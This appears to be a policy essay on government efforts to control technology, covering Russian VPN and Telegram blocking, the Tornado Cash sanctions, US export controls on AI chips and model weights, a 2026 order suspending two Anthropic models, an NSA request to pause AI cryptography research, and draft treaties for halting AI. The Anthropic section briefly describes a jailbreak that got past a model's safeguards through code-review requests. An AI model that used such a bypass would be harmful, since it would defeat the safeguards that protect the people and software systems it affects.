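Roskomnadzor blocked millions of internet addresses to try to stop Telegram, which ran on the same commercial cloud services as many other businesses. Fortune (2020) reported that the blocks accidentally cut Russians off from Amazon and Google cloud services and made university and national news websites unreachable. Ermoshina and Musiani (2021) interviewed technical experts, providers and activists for *The Telegram ban* and found that small and medium-sized internet providers did not always carry out the blocking orders.

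Telegram's Russian users doubled from about 15 million to 30 million during the ban. Pigman notes in *In memoriam* that these users included the head of Roskomnadzor and several ministries. By the time Roskomnadzor gave up in June 2020, it had reduced its blacklist to around 650,000 addresses. Some members of parliament had proposed lifting the ban because the government was using Telegram to inform people about the coronavirus.

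### Russia's second attempt

Re: Russia traces the "sovereign internet" law of 2019 to this failure. The law required every telecommunications operator to install filtering equipment that Roskomnadzor controls, so the regulator no longer needed small providers to cooperate.

Few Russians had any reason to evade the filters until 2022, when the government blocked Instagram, Facebook and other popular services after invading Ukraine. *Kremlin Struggles to Solve a VPN Problem of Its Own Making* (Kolomychenko, 2026) argues that the blocks led tens of millions of people to learn to use VPNs. China, by contrast, blocked Facebook and YouTube in 2009, before most of its citizens could get used to them.

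Estimates of how many Russians use VPNs vary by method. Levada Center's *Problems with access to Internet resources and using VPN* (2025) found that about a third of respondents used them in March 2025. 112.ua's *A VPN Surge in Russia* gives 36% for 2026, up from 23% in 2022. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, a model based on internet searches suggests up to 66 million users, or more than 45% of the population. Surveys may undercount users because some people may not admit to a pollster that they use a VPN. Download counts are a poor substitute because many people install several VPNs as backups. Roskomnadzor, the regulator, has no figure either. In The Moscow Times' *As Kremlin Cuts Off the Internet, VPNs Become a Way of Life* (2026), a VPN industry representative says that if the regulator could track all VPN connections, it could block them.

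In early 2026 the government moved against Telegram again, with better equipment and a state-backed replacement called MAX.

| | 2018–2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the blocking | Internet providers, on Roskomnadzor's orders | Roskomnadzor, through its own filters |
| Access without a VPN | Fairly easy | Down to 5% in early April |
| Telegram's audience | Doubled in two years | Down 49% by June |
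| Unintended damage | Cloud services, universities, national media | Businesses, pro-government channels, soldiers at the front |

The 5% comes from *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (2026), by the Polish research institute OSW, and the June figure from Antipov's *WhatsApp минус 43%, Telegram минус 49%* (2026). The audience took time to leave. Telegram lost only about 1.5% of its users in the first quarter, and in late March, 49% of Russians still read its channels at least once a week, according to Meduza's *49% of Russians still read Telegram channels despite blocking, Levada poll finds* (2026). But Levada Center's *Основные источники информации и доверие им в июле 2026 года* (2026) found that the share who got their news from Telegram channels fell from 28% in February to 13% in July. According to CEPA, other platforms also keep fewer of their users the longer a block lasts.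 A working filter inconveniences users every day, unlike the rarely enforced law that Swedish file sharers soon stopped fearing.

The block did the most harm to the government's media. OSW reports that pro-government Telegram channels lost about 40% of their views in the second half of March, while opposition channels lost 17%, because the opposition's readers were more likely to have VPNs. In a survey by a Russian business association, 85% of companies called the effects of the internet restrictions "critical" or "significant." A state pollster found that support for Vladimir Putin's policies fell from 75.1% in January to 67.8% in early April, although a worsening economy may have contributed. In August, Levada Center's *Проблемы с мобильным интернетом, блокировка мессенджеров, нехватка бензина* (2026) found that internet restrictions had made life seriously harder for one in five people.

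Public anger led the Russian government to postpone a planned charge for heavy use of foreign internet traffic until after the September parliamentary elections, but it did not stop the government's efforts to block VPNs. Within about a week of the vote, ten VPN services reported tighter blocking, according to Meduza's *Russia steps up VPN blocking after parliamentary elections* (2026). The budget for the next three years includes a record 60 billion roubles (about $750 million) for filtering. The government has also forbidden Russian hosting companies to serve VPNs, and in October officials were considering a cap on each person's foreign traffic, as Meduza's *Russia still hasn’t found an effective way to curb VPNs* explains. Such a cap could also affect people who don't use VPNs, since many Russian websites load images or fonts from abroad.

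Roskomnadzor officially aims to block 92% of VPN traffic by 2030. Kolomychenko doubts that either side will win outright. OSW expects many people to give up looking for independent news, which would give the government much of what it wants even if VPNs keep working.

### Sanctions on Tornado Cash

Anyone can read the ledgers of Bitcoin and Ethereum, the two largest cryptocurrency networks, so payments on them are harder to hide than web traffic. A mixer restores some privacy by pooling many people's money. Tornado Cash, a mixer launched on Ethereum in 2019, accepted deposits in fixed amounts. Each depositor could later withdraw the same amount to a different account, using a mathematical proof that did not reveal which deposit was theirs. Tornado Cash ran as a set of smart contracts, which are programs that Ethereum's computers execute automatically. In 2020 its developers gave up the ability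 to change or stop the main contracts.

On August 8, 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, making it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said criminals, including North Korean hackers, had laundered more than $7 billion through it. That figure appears to count every deposit. The analysis company Elliptic could link about $1.5 billion to crime.

The sanctions had no effect on the contracts themselves, but companies reacted immediately. The code-sharing site GitHub removed the program's source code and suspended its developers' accounts. Circle, which issues a digital dollar, froze funds held in the contracts. Someone sent small sums through Tornado Cash to the public accounts of celebrities, who could not refuse them and technically breached the sanctions. In September the Treasury clarified that Americans could still publish and discuss the code, and GitHub restored it.

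Deposits fell by 68% in the first 30 days, according to the analysis company Chainalysis. The drop also made the mixer less useful to the people who stayed. If the number of people who have deposited the same amount falls from 1,000 to 100, the chance of randomly guessing who is withdrawing rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. If law-abiding users were the ones who left, a larger share of those 100 are criminals.

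Some of the companies that assemble Ethereum's transactions into blocks also refused to include any from Tornado Cash. In *Blockchain Censorship* (2023), Wahrstätter and colleagues attributed 46% of blocks to participants who were trying to comply with the sanctions. The affected transactions took about 85% longer to go through, a delay of seconds, because the next willing participant would include them. Complete suppression would have required nearly everyone to cooperate, as with a leaked file.

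Use of Tornado Cash later recovered. Deposits in the first half of 2024 came to roughly $1.8 billion, more than in all of 2023. In March 2024, Elliptic found North Korean hackers using it again after police had closed another mixer they relied on. So the sanctions probably discouraged ordinary users for longer than they discouraged the hackers they were aimed at.

### The Fifth Circuit and Roman Storm

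Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury, with funding from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. On November 26, 2024, the Fifth Circuit appeals court ruled in their favour. The sanctions law lets the government block foreign "property," and the court held that a smart contract nobody can own, change or keep others from using is not property. The court did not decide whether code is speech, and it left Congress to fill the gap in the law. Its reasoning does not protect a service whose operators can still control it. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list in March 2025.

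Governments also prosecuted the developers, who were much easier to reach than the contracts. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to five years and four months in prison for money laundering, and he appealed. American prosecutors charged two other founders, Roman Semenov, who remained abroad, and Roman Storm, who lived in Washington State. The judge in Storm's case refused to dismiss the charges on free-speech grounds, because the government was prosecuting him for running a business, not for publishing code. In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions, so prosecutors could seek a retrial on those. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction.

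Prosecutors have had more success against mixers whose operators held customers' money. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran such a mixer, and accepted the forensic evidence linking him to it.

### What required an authoritarian state

Some of these measures are available to any government, and others depend on powers that courts in a democracy would be likely to restrict.

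| Measure | What officials examined | Could a democracy do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding mines | Electricity use, heat, tips from the public | Yes |
| Closing mines within days by order | The same | Only with a specific law, and owners could go to court |
| Tracing and freezing cryptocurrency | Public ledgers, exchange records | Yes, within limits set by courts |
| Blocking listed websites | Requests for those sites | Yes, as with pirate sites |
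| Filtering all traffic for VPNs | Everyone's connections | Technically, but hard to square with privacy and free speech |
| Punishing VPN sellers | Adverts and payments | Only if selling VPNs were a crime |

In May 2021, British police found a cryptocurrency mine by accident. Officers in the West Midlands raided an industrial unit they thought was a cannabis farm, because it had heavy wiring and a police drone had detected a lot of heat. Inside were about 100 mining computers running on stolen electricity. In Malaysia, the national power company identified nearly 14,000 premises that had stolen electricity for mining between 2020 and August 2025. Finding so many small sites took only the kind of inspection that utilities already carry out to stop theft, although miners who paid their bills would have been harder to find.

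Access to such records can still be disputed. In early 2024 the US Energy Information Administration, a statistical agency, ordered mining companies to report their electricity use. It had identified 137 mining sites from public sources, and it used an emergency procedure to skip the usual public consultation. A mining company and a Texas trade association sued, a federal judge temporarily blocked the survey, and within weeks the agency agreed to destroy the answers it had received.

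## 2022–2026: The first controls on AI chips, models and findings

Frontier AI training is harder to disperse than Bitcoin mining, and American companies design most of the best chips for it. The United States therefore began its restrictions on AI with chips, in October 2022. It has since tried to control model weights, access to models that run on a company's own servers, and mathematical findings made with AI. The chip rules are still in place after four years of revisions. The government withdrew its rule on weights before companies had to comply, and its order against two Anthropic models lasted eighteen days.

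### Limits on chip sales to China

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both how fast they calculated and how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the restricted A100 and H100 but exchanged data more slowly. A year later the department dropped the second limit, so the new chips needed licences too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the H100's calculating speed but more memory. The H20 was poor for training models but good for running finished ones, which depends heavily on memory and which the rules had mostly ignored.

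| Date | What the US government did | Best Nvidia data-centre chips China could legally buy |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Set limits on calculating speed and data exchange | A800, H800 |
| October 2023 | Dropped the data-exchange limit | H20, from 2024 |
| April 2025 | Required licences for the H20 | Nothing comparable |
| August 2025 | Allowed H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue | H20 |
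| January 2026 | Began considering licences for the H200 case by case | H200, for approved buyers |

The H200 is more than six times as fast as the H20. President Trump had announced in December 2025 that the government would take 25% of these sales. A control that earns the government money is easier to keep, but it also gives officials a reason to approve more exports. Meanwhile, China had begun discouraging its companies from buying the H20, partly to secure customers for Chinese chipmakers.

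### Smuggled chips

Nobody counts the chips that cross a border illegally, so estimates of smuggling are very uncertain. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before. Their middle estimate, based largely on reports of particular sales, was 140,000. The *Financial Times*, using sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people in the trade, found that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the April 2025 restriction. That would be about 17,000 chips at $60,000 each, roughly the black-market price of the newest ones. The newspaper could count only the deals it found, so the true number was probably higher.

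Whether 140,000 chips is a lot depends on what the buyers want to do with them. Even if all of them were H100s, they would amount to about 8% of OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025. But DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips, and 140,000 is enough for 68 clusters of that size.

Prosecutors have pursued some of the larger networks. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a case against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. On the day of the announcement, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers.

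In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people, including a co-founder of the server manufacturer Super Micro, over the diversion of servers to China. A company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion worth of them. The prosecutors allege that the defendants set up dummy servers to fool auditors checking that the real ones were still there. If so, the auditors would have had to confirm that the servers worked as well as count them.

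The Commerce Department often does not know where a chip went after its first foreign buyer. In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Galeev and Sastry favour a registry that would track exported chips from owner to owner. The draft treaties on AI take this idea further. But a registry would not cover every way they describe for Chinese companies to get computing power. Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries over the internet, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC may have made millions of restricted chips for the Chinese company Huawei.

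### Did the rules slow Chinese developers?

Chinese models are close behind American ones. In June 2026 nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote that China's open-weight models were only months behind the best American models, according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. In December a person familiar with the American companies told Reuters that some estimates put the gap at 90 days. Both were criticising government restrictions, and a small gap strengthened their argument.

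The gap in computing capacity is much larger. In May 2025, about 75% of the capacity in Epoch AI's database of large AI computing sites was in the United States and 15% was in China, though the database covered only a fraction of the world's chips. Five American companies also owned 71% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025.

Algorithmic progress links the two gaps. If it cuts the compute required for a given capability by a factor of *r* each year, a developer with one-fifth of the compute should be behind by

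ln 5 ÷ ln *r* years.

Barnett cites a range of 3 to 60 for *r*, which gives a delay of between eighteen months and a little under five months. The reported gap of about three months is shorter than either. The calculation is crude, since it compares whole countries and one company can gather a large share of its country's chips. It still suggests that Chinese developers make up part of the difference in other ways. They can read published research, use rented or smuggled chips and, as American companies allege, train their models on the answers of American models.

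DeepSeek became the main example for both sides when its models drew worldwide attention in January 2025. V3 ran on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so its success is better evidence that officials had set the first limits badly than that the controls had failed, as many commentators concluded. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, never money. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025, saying they had encouraged Chinese competitors and cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50%. Huang was protecting his company's sales, while Liang had little to gain by admitting to a shortage. The rules have probably delayed Chinese developers by some months and raised their expenses considerably, and they have also helped Huawei find customers.

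### The Cold War embargo on computers

From 1949, the United States and its allies restricted sales of computers and other strategic goods to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). CoCom lasted 45 years and had 17 members, but no treaty bound them. Only the United States controlled its goods after the first buyer resold them.

Suppliers evaded the embargo throughout. The worst scandal began in the early 1980s, when the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled manufacturing equipment. Norway's trade ministry recorded the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, and Japan's listed them as older, unrestricted models. The suppliers kept updating the software at the Soviet sites for two years. Soviet submarines became quieter and harder to track. The United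 States punished both suppliers, but Galeev and Sastry found no other evasion that led to a strong American response.

They nonetheless conclude that CoCom worked overall. It worked partly because the Soviet Union made poor use of what it smuggled. A truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic committee might all compete for the same IBM computer. The embargo was therefore only partly responsible for the weakness of Soviet computing.

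Galeev and Sastry expect less from today's controls because China is in a stronger position. It sells technology to the rest of the world, hires engineers from leading foreign chip companies, and can retaliate by withholding rare earth minerals. CoCom was also in place before transistors transformed electronics, whereas the United States is trying to assemble a coalition with the AI race already under way. However, a factory could use a smuggled machine tool for decades, while an AI developer has to keep replacing chips to stay near the frontier, so today's smugglers have to succeed again with every new generation of chips.

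### LLaMA and the rule on model weights

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted them on the message board 4chan as a BitTorrent download of roughly 219 gigabytes. Meta sent copyright notices to websites, but people kept sharing copies. Within two weeks of the leak a programmer had run the smallest version on a laptop, and a Stanford team had spent less than $600 training it to follow instructions.

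Such a leak was likely from the start. If 1,000 researchers each had a 0.3% chance of passing the weights on, the chance that at least one would do so was about 95%. That July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

The Biden administration made the first government attempt to control model weights in January 2025, when it issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in its last week. The framework mostly set quotas on chip exports, but it also required a licence to send abroad the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. An H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, so 10,000 of them would need about 290 days to train such a model, and 100,000 would need 29. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries could still send weights to most places without a licence.

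The framework exempted open-weight models. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that export controls generally do not apply to software and information in the public domain. A company therefore needed permission to send its model's weights to one customer in India but not to post them publicly, much as inventors could escape secrecy orders by publishing first. The framework also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one, since restricting it would have achieved little. Every powerful open-weight model released in China would thus have reduced the number of American models that the rule covered.

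Officials would also have had trouble detecting violations. Exporters send weights over the internet, so customs officers don't see them. SIPRI notes that authorities have to rely on investigations and specialised audits, in which experts search a company's computers for evidence of the transfer. Some companies and researchers may not realise that they are exporters.

Nobody found out how well such audits would work for AI. On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the framework's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework. It said the rules would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Those complaints were mainly about the chip quotas. The licence requirement for model weights had fewer opponents, but it was part of the same framework.

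In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to release open-weight models, as Chinese companies were already doing. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released a year later, has about 43 times as many weights as the largest LLaMA model. An American licensing rule would not have bound Moonshot.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A company can keep a model's weights on its own servers and still let millions of people use the model over the internet. Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5 to the public this way in June 2026. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to it because it was so good at finding flaws in software.

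At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including its own employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

The department used its authority over exports, which also covers "deemed exports" to foreigners inside the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model. This use was bold because Anthropic's customers received only the models' answers, not their weights, and the department had advised in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not in itself an export. Anthropic objected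 to the government's evidence and procedure but complied.

It did so by shutting off both models for everyone, including Americans. An AI company may know a customer's billing address, but it rarely knows their citizenship. Many customers had also built the models into their own products, and Anthropic could not see who was using those. For example, a foreign engineer at an American bank might use Fable 5 through the bank's software without opening an account. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for such hidden connections and to consider checking their users' nationality.

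The two sides disagreed about the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details, but that officials seemed to be worried about a "jailbreak," a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the technique had turned up only minor vulnerabilities, which other companies' models could also find. It argued that banning models on that basis would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the warning had come from the chief executive of Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Officials thought the evidence was sufficient, and a senior official told Politico that they had imposed the order only "after begging them for hours to work with us."

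The shutdown also affected people the government did not want to hinder. The European Union had negotiated for weeks to get an offer of access to Mythos, then lost it within days. In the open letter, cybersecurity experts complained that the order had taken the best tools from defenders. The NSA's red teams, which test systems by attacking them, lost access to Mythos the same month, according to an official cited by Defense One (2026).

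Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how the order ended. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted American companies and agencies. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the order, and Fable 5 was available to the public worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained restricted, and Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to more organisations, including foreign ones.

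### What one letter could do

The speed of the shutdown is encouraging for anyone hoping to enforce a halt. After a single letter from the government, Anthropic cut off all users' access to two of the world's most capable models within about a day. The government did not have to monitor users, because Anthropic controlled the servers and had too much to lose by disobeying. The government could not withdraw an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 with a similar letter.

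But the order restricted use rather than development, which a halt would have to restrict. Anthropic still had the weights and the chips, and its American employees could keep building the next model. Chatham House argues that restricting models just before release does not slow the development of frontier models. The ban on foreign employees came closer to hindering research, because AI companies hire from all over the world, but it covered only two models and ended before it could have had much effect.

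The order was also politically fragile. Export controls on encryption had lasted much longer, partly because few ordinary customers noticed what they were missing. In June 2026, hundreds of millions of people could notice at once, and foreign politicians saw that Washington could switch off services their countries relied on. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on such services "can be unplugged overnight." If other governments respond by building their own models or adopting Chinese ones, a future American order will reach fewer people.

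Since then officials have often got what they wanted by asking companies. An executive order of June 2 had invited companies to submit models for testing 30 days before release, after lobbying had reportedly reduced the period from 90 days. Later that month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the government had requested it, The Information reported. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios article (VandeHei, 2026), the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without announcing it. Outsiders cannot judge how well such a system works, because they do not know which models it stopped or why.

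### The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers discovered with an AI model, one on a proposed digital signature scheme and one on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack threatened any system in use. But over the following months, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet while they were testing unreleased models.

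The companies told the government. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared that China might steal the work and finish it. The NSA asked the companies to pause, and *The New York Times* reported on December 3 that the agency also wanted any further research confined to a small team coordinating with it.

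On December 2, the government publicly warned everyone to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It rests on different mathematics, so the weaknesses do not affect it. Bitcoin, which relies on older cryptography, fell sharply. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that both companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They also promised stronger safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

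The statement did not mention a pause, and it cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The press accounts differ on who complied.

| Company | Evidence of a pause |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A source told Reuters that its work had been on hold since October |
| Google | Sources told Reuters that its research had practically stopped in November |
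| OpenAI | Its research chief told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography |

The OpenAI instruction comes from The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*, and the other two entries come from the Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Reuters' sources said that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request, but Axios thought it unclear whether all three had. No company has publicly confirmed a pause, though Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies conduct such sensitive work.

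All three probably stopped at least some of their research, since Reuters' sources gave a separate date for two of them and the third's instruction came from a named executive. If so, officials halted a line of AI research at three leading companies for weeks without a law, and kept it secret for months. They could do this because only a few organisations had sufficiently capable models, and those companies had reported their own discoveries. A government that relies on companies to report their discoveries will miss any that they keep secret.

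The restricted subject is also hard to define. OpenAI's instruction reportedly covers mathematical and algorithmic problems that "might" break cryptography, and researchers often cannot tell in advance which problems those are. George Davida had raised the same objection to the Study Group of 1980. Anthropic had recently published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum methods. The joint statement describes these papers as unrelated to the new weaknesses, but a broad definition of the subject would presumably cover them.

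### Clearances and a first look

The NSA is considering rules that would go further than its request. According to Geo News, people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, and the agency would see significant code-breaking results first. Companies would also have to limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses. This last rule would require the most surveillance, because a company would have to check all its users' questions for dangerous ones.

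The agency has shown its proposals to the companies, but Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would be binding, which companies they would cover or who would enforce them. The government usually requires security clearances for people who do secret work for it, and has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. Congress has still not given the NSA the kind of power over private research that the nuclear authorities have.

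Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the effort to fail because foreign companies can do the same research, and told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. If Chinese models are only 90 days behind, that delay is about two-thirds of the American lead in this field. The estimate assumes that Chinese companies are looking for the same weaknesses and that the general gap between models applies to cryptography, and there is no public evidence for either.

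The pause could still be worthwhile if it gives defenders time to replace the vulnerable methods. Anthropic and OpenAI now aim to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. A delay of a few months would therefore cover much of their transition, though many other organisations will take longer. But the pause has also stopped some of the people best able to find the remaining weaknesses. The clearance rule could exclude more of them, since American AI companies employ many foreign experts. If the government classified the results, some non-American cryptographers could also lose access to their own work.

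## 2025–2026: What proposed AI halts would monitor and prohibit

The first US controls on AI let domestic companies train more capable models, which a halt would forbid. The most detailed proposal for a halt, a draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in 2025, would limit the size of training runs, put most AI chips under supervision and ban some research. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2026 has a similar aim, but its prohibitions depend on what a model can do rather than how much computation went into it.

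### Limits on training

The United States and China would lead the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimated that if American developers stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only these two countries stopped, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up.

The draft measures the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations.

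| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Legal with approval, using listed methods only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Illegal, apart from special exemptions |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Illegal, apart from special exemptions |

The upper limit is about a third of the compute DeepSeek used to train V3, so developers could not legally repeat a training run of that size. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the limit. People could keep using these models but could not make large changes to them.

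To get approval for a medium-sized run, a developer would have to show all its code and data to a new international agency. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and agree in writing, so either country's inspectors could block a run by a company from the other country. The agency could make approval the default for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they chose to limit computation instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

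### Sixteen chips

Inspectors cannot enforce a limit on operations if they don't know where the computers are. The treaty would give governments 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a bigger centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

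The number comes from a calculation of what somebody could do with 16 unwatched chips. Scher and colleagues assume low-precision arithmetic at half the chip's maximum speed, or about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second. Sixteen chips then manage 1.6 × 10^16, and the time needed to reach the lower limit is

10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

or 7.3 days. The upper limit is a hundred times higher, so reaching it would take two years. The assumed speed is optimistic. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, it would take about five years. The limit on further training of existing models offers less protection, since 16 chips at the faster speed would reach it in 73 days.

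Larger clusters are faster but easier to find. For each cluster size, the table shows the draft's rough judgement of how hard it is to find and the time it would need to reach the upper limit, assuming the same speed per chip.

| Number of H100s | How hard to find | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
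| 100 | Perhaps quite difficult below this size | 4 months |
| 16 | Likely to be a challenge | 2 years |

A few hundred chips could thus exceed the upper limit within months, and the authorities might not find them. But training a frontier model takes far more compute than the limit allows. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold above which the Biden administration wanted to require licenses for exporting model weights, would take 1,000 chips more than three years. The draft's low limit therefore leaves a margin for clusters that inspectors miss, as long as training methods do not improve much.

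Governments could look for chips within their borders by requiring owners to report them, studying sales records and interviewing the technicians who build data centres. Finding out whether a government is hiding its own chips is much harder.

The treaty relies on chokepoints in the supply chain to control new chips. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of one essential type of machine, and two or three companies dominate production of the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Owners would also need approval for later transfers, whereas regulators enforcing current US export rules often lose track of a chip after its first foreign buyer. Phone chips look different enough from AI chips that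 most of the electronics industry could carry on. These chokepoints may weaken as China builds its own supply chain.

### Cameras, seals and sites

Scher and colleagues model much of this on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency monitors over 700 declared facilities with more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Most of this monitoring is automatic, and inspectors visit to check the equipment and records.

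The draft treaty starts by gathering chips together so that inspectors have fewer sites to monitor. OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025, divided into clusters of 16 H100s, would make over 100,000 sites, too many for any agency to monitor the way the IAEA monitors reactors. If inspectors still had too many sites to visit, they could order a country to concentrate its chips further.

Cameras and seals would also reveal less in a data centre. An unbroken seal shows that nobody has opened a container of uranium, but a chip can switch from answering questions to training a new model without anyone touching it, so inspectors would have to check what the chips are computing. They could compare a site's electricity use and network traffic with the work its owner declared, and rerun some of that work to see whether the results match. They could also limit the speed of the connections between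 chips, because training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

In principle, chips could report on their own use, which would make permanent inspectors unnecessary, but current chips are too easy to tamper with. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand a capable government trying to cheat in secret.

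The nuclear precedent is mixed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, and there would probably be more nuclear states without it. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons, and North Korea withdrew and did the same. Scher and colleagues compare the creation of a single superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange, so by their own standard an AI agreement with the same record would be inadequate. They present the precedents as evidence that governments can agree to such measures, which is a weaker claim than that the measures will work.

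### Research that would become illegal

Chip limits alone would not stay effective for long because algorithms keep improving. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a hundredfold safety margin would disappear in a little over four years. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer design behind today's language models alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

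The treaty would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train. It would also cover work on better AI chips and on training methods that could escape inspection. Countries could not let anyone fund, teach or publish the prohibited part of this research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

The US tools that Scher and colleagues mention for doing this are the arms-export regulations, secrecy orders on patents, and the rule that treats sharing technology with a foreigner as an export. Officials used the first two against cryptographers in the 1970s, and a treaty would not remove the First Amendment doubts about them. Congress could pass a clearer law, as it did for nuclear secrets, though the courts have not settled how far even the nuclear secrets law reaches.

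The number of people to monitor depends on how broadly the authorities define the group. Leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and around a million work for the most important chip companies. Even the group of 5,000 is roughly a hundred times larger than the few dozen cryptographers whose papers the NSA reviewed in the early 1980s.

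Some AI researchers would need new jobs under a halt. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. Scher and colleagues suggest similar incentives for AI researchers. Paying researchers would require much less surveillance than policing them, and it would address the most obvious reason to break the ban.

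### Twenty-eight ways to check on research

Scher's 2026 catalogue sorts enforcement mechanisms into four groups. Nearly all of them would reduce privacy, but for different people.

| Purpose | Mechanisms | What the authorities would examine | Whose privacy it would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding secret projects | 8 | Tips, communications, payments, searched homes and computers | Researchers, officials and people close to them |
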